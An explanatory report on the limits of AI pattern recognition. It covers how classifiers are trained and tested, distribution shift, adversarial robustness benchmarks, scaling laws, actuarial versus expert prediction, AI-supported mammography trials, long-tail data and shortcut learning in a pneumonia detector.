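# Limits of AI pattern recognition: large data, unusual situations and deliberate fooling

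## What does an AI system learn when it learns a pattern?

Pattern recognition is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems to sort inputs, such as photographs, recordings or sentences, into categories. Progress was slow at first. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) retells the episode as typical of promises the field went on to break. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began to judge projects by their scores on shared data, and the field moved towards machine learning. In machine learning, a program adjusts its own numbers until its answers fit a large collection of examples, rather than following rules written by people.

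The method works very well but has a reputation for failing oddly. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, a guide from an American non-profit research organisation, gives the common view of its strengths and weaknesses. AI can "recognize common images and objects better than human beings", but its success is specific to the task and depends on the data and the surroundings, and people can fool it in ways that would not fool a person. This view combines two separate complaints, one about unfamiliar situations and one about deliberate deception. To judge either, we need to know what a system learns from its examples and what a score of "99% accurate" measures.

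### From pixels to an answer

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several categories. Much of the research on classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories (frogs, trucks, ships and so on), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The program therefore receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, as lecture slides from UC Davis explain.

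The step from that list to an answer is arithmetic. Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, works it through for an image of only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three categories: cat, dog and ship. Each category has four weights, one per pixel, and an offset. The score for "cat" is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same sum gives 437.9 with the dog weights and 60.75 with the ship weights. (The slide shows 61.95 for ship, which leaves out the offset of −1.2.) The system picks the label with the highest score, so it answers "dog". If the photograph shows a cat, these weights are bad, and training searches for better ones.

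That search requires a measure of how wrong the program was. MIT's *Introduction to Learning*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual one. A function called softmax first turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The loss is minus the logarithm of the share that went to the correct category. In the chapter's example, a photograph of a guitarfish gets a share of 40% for "guitarfish", so the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. A share of 99% would give a loss of about 0.01. This smoother measure is used instead of a count of mistakes because finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable.

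Training lowers the average loss over all the labelled examples. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that does, and repeats the process many times. A Stanford-type classifier for CIFAR-10 would have 30,730 adjustable numbers. Modern neural networks stack many layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps in between, and most have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training data.

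By the end, the system has learned a setting of the weights that gives a low average loss on those examples. The formula contains no definition of a cat. Using anything in the 3,072 numbers that goes along with the label "cat" often enough will lower the loss, whether it is the shape of an ear or the sofa under the cat.

The MIT chapter illustrates the point with an arithmetic puzzle. Someone finds an unknown symbol in an old mathematics book, with four examples of its use: 2 ⋆ 3 = 36, 7 ⋆ 1 = 49, 5 ⋆ 2 = 100 and 2 ⋆ 2 = 16. Most people conclude that ⋆ means "multiply, then square", which makes 3 ⋆ 5 equal to 225. But a rule that multiplies and squares numbers below ten, and returns zero for all others, fits the four examples just as well. People reject that rule because it looks silly, but a training procedure does not make that judgment. When several rules fit the examples, the form of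 the function and the search method determine which one is learned, and it may not be the one a person would pick.

### The usual test, and what it takes for granted

A program could get a perfect score on its training images by storing them, so engineers keep some labelled images out of training and score the finished classifier on those. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

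The error on the held-back images (the empirical error) is an estimate of the expected error, which is the average error over everything the same source might ever supply. That source, called the training distribution, is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test images played no part in building the model, each was drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them. With 10,000 images, chance shifts the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point, at the usual 95% confidence level.

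*No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that, when the conditions hold, the guarantee needs no assumption about the model. However the model works internally, its score on a properly drawn test will be close to its true performance on the distribution the test came from.

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain that a test drawn from the same source as the training data works because every correlation in the training data reappears in the test with the same strength, whether or not it is causal. If most ships in the training photographs are on blue water, most ships in the test photographs will be too, and a classifier that relies on the water will pass. Its score is accurate, but doesn't show which cue the classifier used.

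For years researchers worried more about the condition that test images stay out of model-building, because thousands of teams were tuning their systems against the same few public test sets. That worry proved largely misplaced. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The requirement of a single unchanging distribution is much easier to break, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* when they deliberately tried to meet it. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, by returning to the same image sources and following the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they also kept to photographs uploaded in a similar period.

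Every model tested did worse on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older one from 93.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet the best model fell from 83% to 72%. The newest models lost the least, but they should have lost the most if tuning against the old test had caused the drop. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Keeping only the easiest candidate images restored the old ImageNet scores almost exactly. So a slight difference in how two teams selected photographs, while following the same procedure, was enough to lower the best model's ImageNet score by eleven points. Classifiers in ordinary use face much larger differences.

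### Three tests for one classifier

The usual test is one of three that organise the subject. The classifier is f, an input is x, its correct answer is y, and the loss is L, which here can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. E is the average over cases.

The average-case test is the familiar one:

E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from the training distribution D.

Clean accuracy is the other side of this error: the share of unaltered test inputs that the system classifies correctly.

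The shifted-case test keeps the formula and changes the source:

E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) from some other distribution D′.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. Beery (2024), in the MIT lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization*, lists changes of weather, of city or country, and of measuring instrument. Examples include tissue slides from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from a camera in a new place. The right answers can also change. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary by region in the United States. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats a drop in performance under shift as expected.

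D′ can also be a small part of D made up only of rare cases, and the average-case test barely detects failures on these. If a kind of case makes up 1% of the distribution, a system that gets every such case wrong loses only one percentage point of clean accuracy. The shifted-case test gives a separate result for each D′ that somebody thought of and collected labelled examples for, so it never gives one final number.

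The worst-case test adds an opponent:

E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], where the maximum runs over every change δ with |δ| ≤ ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this form central to the field in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In it, δ is a list of small changes, one for each number in the image, and |δ| is the size of the largest change. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that no colour value changes by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard for ImageNet is 4/255. Researchers choose budgets this small so that the correct answer stays the same. An adversarial example is an input that an opponent has altered in this way to cause a mistake.

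Because the "max" is inside the brackets, the opponent picks a new δ for each image after seeing it and, in the standard setting, with full knowledge of the classifier. Random noise of the same size is a much weaker test because it only samples the possible changes, while the opponent searches them for one that fools the classifier. In a CIFAR-10 image, each of 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, which gives up to roughly 10 to the power 3,780 altered images, and the opponent needs only one that works. A later part of this report explains how gradients are used to find one.

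The corresponding score, robust accuracy, is in principle the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is intractable in general. Their public ranking uses a fixed set of four attacks in sequence, running each one only on the images that the system still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The published figure is therefore the share of test inputs still classified correctly after all four attacks, within a stated limit on the changes. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a better attack could only lower it.

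Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the opponent can choose to leave the input unchanged. The gap between the two is wide even for systems trained specifically to resist attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench ranking has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model, trained without regard to attacks, has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

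This example, including all its numbers, is invented to compare the tests. A harbour authority trains a classifier to sort colour photographs of vessels into five types, and tests it on 10,000 new photographs from the same camera. The classifier gets 9,900 right. Fog is rare in this harbour and appears in only 100 of the test photographs. The classifier gets 40 of those right, compared with 9,860 of the 9,900 clear ones. The authority then installs the same classifier at a second harbour, where 30% of photographs show fog. Finally, a security team attacks the original 10,000 test photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the classifier gets only 200 right.

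| Test (invented numbers) | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 10,000 from the first harbour | 9,900 | 99% |
| Rare cases only | the 100 in fog | 40 | 40% |
| Shifted-case | 10,000 from the second harbour | about 8,172 | about 82% |
| Worst-case | the first 10,000, each altered within 8/255 | 200 | 2% |

The classifier has the same weights in all four rows. The 99% was a correct estimate for the first harbour in its usual weather. The 82% is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that the second harbour differs from the first only in the amount of fog. No reader could have worked out the 2% from the other rows, because a classifier can do well in fog and badly against an opponent, or the reverse.

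### Language models and multimodal models

A language model is also a classifier. Its basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, so it has a very large number of categories, one per token, and uses the same softmax and the same loss. The text itself contains the correct answers. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, this meant developers no longer needed human labels and could train on whatever they could collect from the internet. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input. It converts a picture into numbers and processes them along with the tokens, so a small change to the pixels still passes through the weights and affects the scores.

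In other ways, these models are less like the harbour classifier. Users can prompt them for almost any task. Developers train them further to follow instructions, and current models work through problems in steps and use tools, including programs that crop and enlarge part of an image. The harbour classifier calculates its answer once, whereas a model that reasons in steps can check its first reading against the rest of the picture and revise it. A user can also tell the model about an unusual fact that the image doesn't show. The opponent has more options too, because the input now includes written instructions, which a budget in colour steps doesn't limit.

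Generative models make these tests harder to run. Sculley and colleagues argue that the assumption of independent draws from one source is "broken beyond repair" for such models. Each output depends on earlier ones in the conversation, and the space of possible inputs is so vast that checking whether two distributions match is of little use. Their most serious concern is that the test questions may already be in the training data. Every major language model they had tried produced detailed information about Kaggle's standard test sets. They want evaluators to score these models on tasks unlike anything in their training, which would in effect make a version of the shifted-case test the main one.

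## Why does more data make AI so good at finding patterns?

Psychologists were measuring the average accuracy of formulas decades before anyone trained an image classifier. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest comparison between a formula and human experts to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as the crime, the sentence and any earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

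Sources differ on the exact figures. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts, reports that the count had a hit rate of 69% on the failures it predicted, while *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports 51%. Both report hit rates of 30% and 51% for two of the psychiatrists.

The extracts come from a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Meehl collected between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. In a typical study, counsellors predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students, while a clerk predicted the same grades by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers,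 plus several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For the men, the clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual grades, and the counsellors' had 0.35. For the women, the correlations were 0.70 for the clerk and 0.69 for the counsellors. Meehl was cautious about generalising, because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

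Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies on subjects including medical diagnosis, bankruptcies and football results. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The experts never had less information than the formula, and in most studies they had more. The eight exceptions had no subject or profession in common, and more experienced experts did no better against the formula. Recht cites a separate 2006 review of 48 comparisons with similar results: 52% favoured the formula, 38% were ties and 10% favoured the experts.

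*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a statistician's online notebook, accepts this record but questions whether the experiments reflect experts' normal working conditions. People are often good at judging everyday problems when they meet them in their usual form. This objection has some force against studies in which experts rated cases on paper, but less against the study of the Minnesota counsellors, who interviewed their students and still did no better than a clerk with two numbers.

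### What an average rewards

Recht, who also led the retesting of ImageNet classifiers, argues that this record is unsurprising because the rules of Meehl's contests made the formula win almost by definition. The contests had a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and the score was an average over many cases.

The argument starts by sorting people into groups with identical recorded data. A rule that uses only the recorded data must give everyone in a group the same prediction. The group's average score then depends only on that prediction and the share of its members who had the outcome. So whatever the scoring method, the best prediction depends only on that past rate.

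In an invented group of 100 patients with identical records, 70 will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for everyone is right 70 times. A doctor who knows that about 30 won't recover, but can't tell which, might pick 30 at random. The doctor will then be right about 49 of the 70 who recover and 9 of the 30 who don't, or about 58 in all. To do better than 70, the doctor needs information that isn't in the record.

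Recht calls this metrical determinism: once people agree on how to keep score, the score determines which method is best. The argument is sound but narrower than the slogan suggests. It doesn't apply when an expert notices something outside the record, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home. It also assumes that past rates will hold in future. Recht points out that formulas become less accurate as populations change, yet some medical risk scores stay in use unchanged for decades. An average may also miss what matters most to the person affected by a decision.

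Meehl also thought that open-ended questions would always need an expert, but AI can now answer some of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with no list of answers to choose from. They scored 74% without the language model GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

The largest gap in the argument is that its best rule requires knowing every group's rate, and in practice those rates have to come from past cases. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups. Burgess's 21 facts, each scored as favourable or not, allow 2,097,152 groups, so 3,000 parolees would leave almost all of them empty. Grouping photographs this way is hopeless, since hardly any two have the same 3,072 numbers. A learning system therefore needs a way to use examples that only partly resemble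 a new case.

### Pooling weak cues

Burgess's count solves the problem by letting each fact contribute separately, so every parolee of a given age provides evidence about age, whatever else was true of him. Each fact may be a poor guide by itself. Suppose each cue points to the right answer 60% of the time, and the cues make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of 21 cues is right about 83% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. Real cues overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a program, unlike a person, can add up thousands of them.

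A program also adds them up the same way every time. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality questionnaires whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. Grove and Meehl report that every formula predicted the true diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. Each formula applied the same weights to every case, which the clinician had not done. The effect is small, but it has appeared in 15 studies. It may owe little to the clinicians' insight, since other work found that randomly chosen weights do about as well.

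More examples help because they make faint cues measurable. For example, the lower half of the picture might be mostly blue in 52% of ship photographs and 48% of truck photographs. With 100 photographs of each, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about seven percentage points, more than the true difference of four. With 10,000 of each, chance shifts it by only about 0.7 points, so the cue becomes usable. This chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times the data makes it possible to detect cues a tenth as strong.

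*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a numerical prediction for language models. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The noise in a text of P tokens is about 1/√P. A model can learn only correlations stronger than this noise, so the distance over which it can use earlier tokens grows as P^(1/(2β)). With n tokens of usable context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount that shrinks as n^(−γ). Together, these relationships imply that the avoidable part of the loss should shrink as P^(−γ/(2β)).

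The team estimated γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple machine-written stories and at 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, a value chosen here to simplify the arithmetic, training on a hundred times as many stories would let a model use text from ten times as far back and would roughly halve the avoidable loss. With the measured values of β, the predicted slopes closely matched the learning curves of small language models that the team trained from scratch.

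### The scaling law

For many kinds of system, one short formula describes how error falls as data grows:

error = a·D^(−b) + c.

Here D is the number of training examples, not the training distribution as in the three tests above. The constant a sets how large the error is to begin with, and the exponent b sets how fast it falls as D grows. The floor c is the error that remains no matter how much data of the same kind one adds, for example because some labels are wrong or the input doesn't contain the answer. The law applies to the average-case test, where training and test examples come from the same source.

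In this invented example, a is 2.54, b is 0.3 and c is 2%. Ten times as much data roughly halves the reducible error, a·D^(−b), because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.50.

| Training examples | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | 6% |
| 10,000,000 | 2% | 4% |

The first 9,000 extra examples remove 16 percentage points of error, while the last nine million remove two. Returns diminish because strong, common patterns stand out from the noise early, and the remaining patterns are fainter or rarer. As the total error approaches c, even halving the reducible part makes little difference.

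Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) made this pattern widely known with their experiments in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. At the Chinese company Baidu, they trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, usually doubling the portion each time, and used about 50 years of processor time. With fewer than about 25 images per category, their ImageNet classifiers did little better than guessing. With more images, error fell along a steady power law, as it did in the other fields they tried. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope.

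The networks had to grow along with the data. A speech model with 1.7 million adjustable numbers stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

The slopes varied greatly between tasks. The last column here follows from the exponents, on the assumption that the floor is zero.

| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | about 9 times as much |
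| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times as much |
| Translation | 0.128 | about 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 36,000 times as much |

Simple theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would require only four times or twice the data. Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers fit the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor, c, can make the exponent look less than half its true size. With the floor included, its small language models gave a data exponent of about 0.5. That figure isn't directly comparable with Baidu's, because Baidu used different networks, which grew with the data. Still, the 36,000 in the table is best read as a sign of slow progress, and is too uncertain to plan a budget around.

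Researchers still dispute where the law comes from. A popular explanation is that data contain a few very common patterns and many rare ones, with frequencies that follow a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks to predict random walks on a random graph, where the frequencies follow no power law. Error still followed a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. So uneven frequencies can't be the whole explanation, though they may determine the exponent for language.

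Later work extended the law. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) treats error as a function of data and model size together. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, tested the formula on older methods and ordinary tables of data on subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and heart disease. For the study, 127 graduate students ran the same protocol, with 11,536 training runs in all. The formula fitted 78% of the 1,648 resulting curves well, and the median exponent among the good fits was 0.495. It mostly failed for one method, the lasso, which under the fixed settings ignored every cue when there were few examples. Even when students used the same instructions and random seed, their exponents typically differed by about 14%.

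The floor, c, is harder to estimate than the slope. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent estimates of the same law, each from 128 training runs. The curves agreed closely near the data, but the estimates of c varied widely. A developer can therefore predict the effect of the next tenfold increase fairly well, but can predict where improvement will stop much less reliably.

### Two large tests

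Breast screening comes close to Recht's conditions. The images are standardised, the main question has two possible answers, and a screening programme is judged by its average results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, which is the usual practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

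Screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Chance alone would produce such a difference about 3% of the time. These figures count a cancer as missed if it came to light between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's main aim, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89). False alarms were equally common, at 1.5% of the women without cancer in each group.

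Sánchez compares these results with an earlier analysis of the same trial, in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, rather than the drop of 0.2 in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found years later, and some may never have caused harm. We can't tell how many were of each kind, because the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

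Other screening trials found smaller gains. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a South Korean study found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, and a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI found 4% more, a difference that could be due to chance. These trials changed the radiologists' work in different ways, so the review advises against averaging their results. In all three, radiologists still read images, and the Swedish result in particular came from people and software working together.

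In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models to match pictures with text from the web, using 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion different pairs. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so the smaller sets were repeated many times. Any difference between the models therefore came from the variety of the examples rather than from extra computing.

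On ImageNet, the largest model's error fell from 29.6% to 25.6% with the first tenfold increase in data, but only to 24.9% with the second. Across the standard tests as a group, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference. But when the same model had to work out where in the world a photograph of a household object came from, its error fell almost as much the second time, from 64.6% to 59.1% and then to 53.7%. Ten billion pairs already include plenty of examples of anything common. Telugu, an Indian language, makes up less than 0.04% of the web, and on subjects with so little coverage a model may still be improving quickly after its overall score has levelled off.

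More pairs help only if the text mentions what the model needs to learn. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to OpenCLIP, another family of models trained on pictures and captions. People rarely write down what a viewer can see for themselves or what is absent from a picture. Larger models and more data steadily reduced OpenCLIP's error on ImageNet, but they did not reduce its error on questions about the relative positions of objects, and its error on questions involving negation stayed at around 87%.

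## Why do rare cases and unusual details defeat a learned pattern?

OpenCLIP's trouble with negation suggests that collecting more examples can't fix every failure. The right fix depends on the cause. A system may have had too few examples of a certain kind of case. It may have learned a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but has no lasting connection with it. Or its inputs may lack the fact that settles the case. All three look like trouble with unusual cases, and people often confuse them.

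### Too few examples

Suppose a system can meet a thousand unusual kinds of situation, and each kind makes up one case in a million. Together they make up 0.1% of all cases, so a system that gets every one of them wrong and everything else right still scores 99.9%. A test of 10,000 cases would include only about ten of these unusual cases. Yet if the system handled ten million cases a day, it would get about 10,000 of them wrong.

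Such a collection of kinds, each rare but together a noticeable share of the whole, is usually called the long tail. Training data cover it poorly. In a million randomly drawn examples, about 37% of the thousand kinds would not appear at all, and another 37% would appear exactly once. Ten million examples would include about ten of each kind. But a real tail also contains kinds that turn up once in a hundred million cases, so a larger collection covers more kinds but still leaves the rarer ones poorly covered.

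*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each category as a mixture of smaller groups. Photographs of birds, for example, divide by species, angle and setting. A system often can't do well on a group until it has at least one example from it. If it has only one, the rest of the data may give no clue to that example's label, and the system must memorise the label. Feldman measures memorisation by comparing a system trained with the example to one trained without it. If the first gives the example its label 95% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.75.

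Feldman argues that memorising unusual examples can help a system with new cases, although traditional theory discouraged it. A single example might come from a group that is merely uncommon, and so likely to turn up again, or from one so rare that it never will. The system can't tell which from one example, so if it doesn't memorise unusual examples, it also fails to learn the uncommon groups, which together make up a large share of a long-tailed distribution.

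Feldman's numerical illustration has 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples. The second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their group. With ten categories to choose from, even the best possible learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong, because those cases come from groups that never appeared in training. A learner that doesn't fit the one-off examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

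Training methods that protect privacy limit the influence of any single example, which also stops a model memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers in which such a method reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same model without the protection. On handwritten digits the figures were 98% and 99.2%. These results are some evidence for the theory, although privacy methods also add noise to training, which can lower accuracy by itself. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) finds further theoretical support but says it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples also help a system handle new combinations of rare features.

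In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five public collections of captioned pictures. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that match pictures with text or generate pictures from it. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of points. In a hypothetical case, a model that gained ten points on some bird when the number of pictures rose from 100 to 1,000 would need 9,000 more pictures for the next ten points, and 90,000 more for the ten after that.

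Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. The team built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to narrow for larger models. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than rarity, since a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small snakes however many pictures one has seen. But the straight-line relationship held when the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million, and when it used models trained entirely on synthetic pictures. Collecting more data from the web probably won't supply enough examples of rare concepts, because a concept that was rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others.

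Language models have the same weakness with facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models recalled rare facts much less reliably than facts that appeared often in their training text, and the gap remained significant in larger models. Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that the more often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appear together in training, the more likely a model is to encode the relation between them in a simple, linear form.

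A new combination of common things causes much less trouble. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, on scenes whose objects had each appeared in training but never all together. Given a caption for such a scene, the models found the right picture about as often as they did for familiar combinations. Their success tracked the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies in training. By that measure, an object seen a million times paired with one seen a hundred times counts the same as two objects seen 10,000 times each, so a rare object lowers the expected success even when the other is common. The study tested only which objects were in a scene, and the team expected harder cases, such as which object has which colour, to be less predictable.

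Models can handle rare cases better if they train on more examples of them or see the existing examples more often, though repetition can't help with a kind of case that has no examples. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that shows a model rare concepts more often than they occur in the dataset. Its model beat a standard one on rare concepts after training on half as many samples, with negligible loss on common concepts.

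### The wrong cue

A system can also fail on cases for which it had plenty of examples, if it learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but no better than guessing when position no longer depended on shape. In training, shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) had all predicted the right answer, so nothing in the examples favoured shape over the other cues.

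Networks can also learn misleading patterns from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". More photographs from the same source rarely fix this. If 95% of cow photographs show grass, about 95% will still show it in a collection a thousand times larger, and the extra data will only give a more exact estimate of how well grass predicts a cow. The larger collection has more cows on beaches, but their share of the average loss is no greater than before.

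The best-known medical case is a pneumonia detector. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. They tested it on new patients from both, and on patients from a third system in Indiana. Their main measure was AUC rather than accuracy. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

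| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The detector did better on X-rays from the two training hospitals combined than on those from either hospital alone, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays counted as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data but about 20% of the other X-rays. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image reaches an AUC of 0.861.

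Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for over 99.9% of those from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray gave strong clues, but the network could also identify an NIH image from most of its other regions. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department X-rays from inpatient ones every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

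The detector's score dropped from 0.931 at the training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana, but it did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai. This suggests that the 0.931 overstated its skill from the start, rather than that its skill collapsed outside the training hospitals. The Indiana figure is also uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

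A further experiment gives clearer evidence of harm. The team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the two systems. With an even split, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The amount of data and the number of pneumonia cases were unchanged, but the hospital had become a better cue for pneumonia and the network relied on it more.

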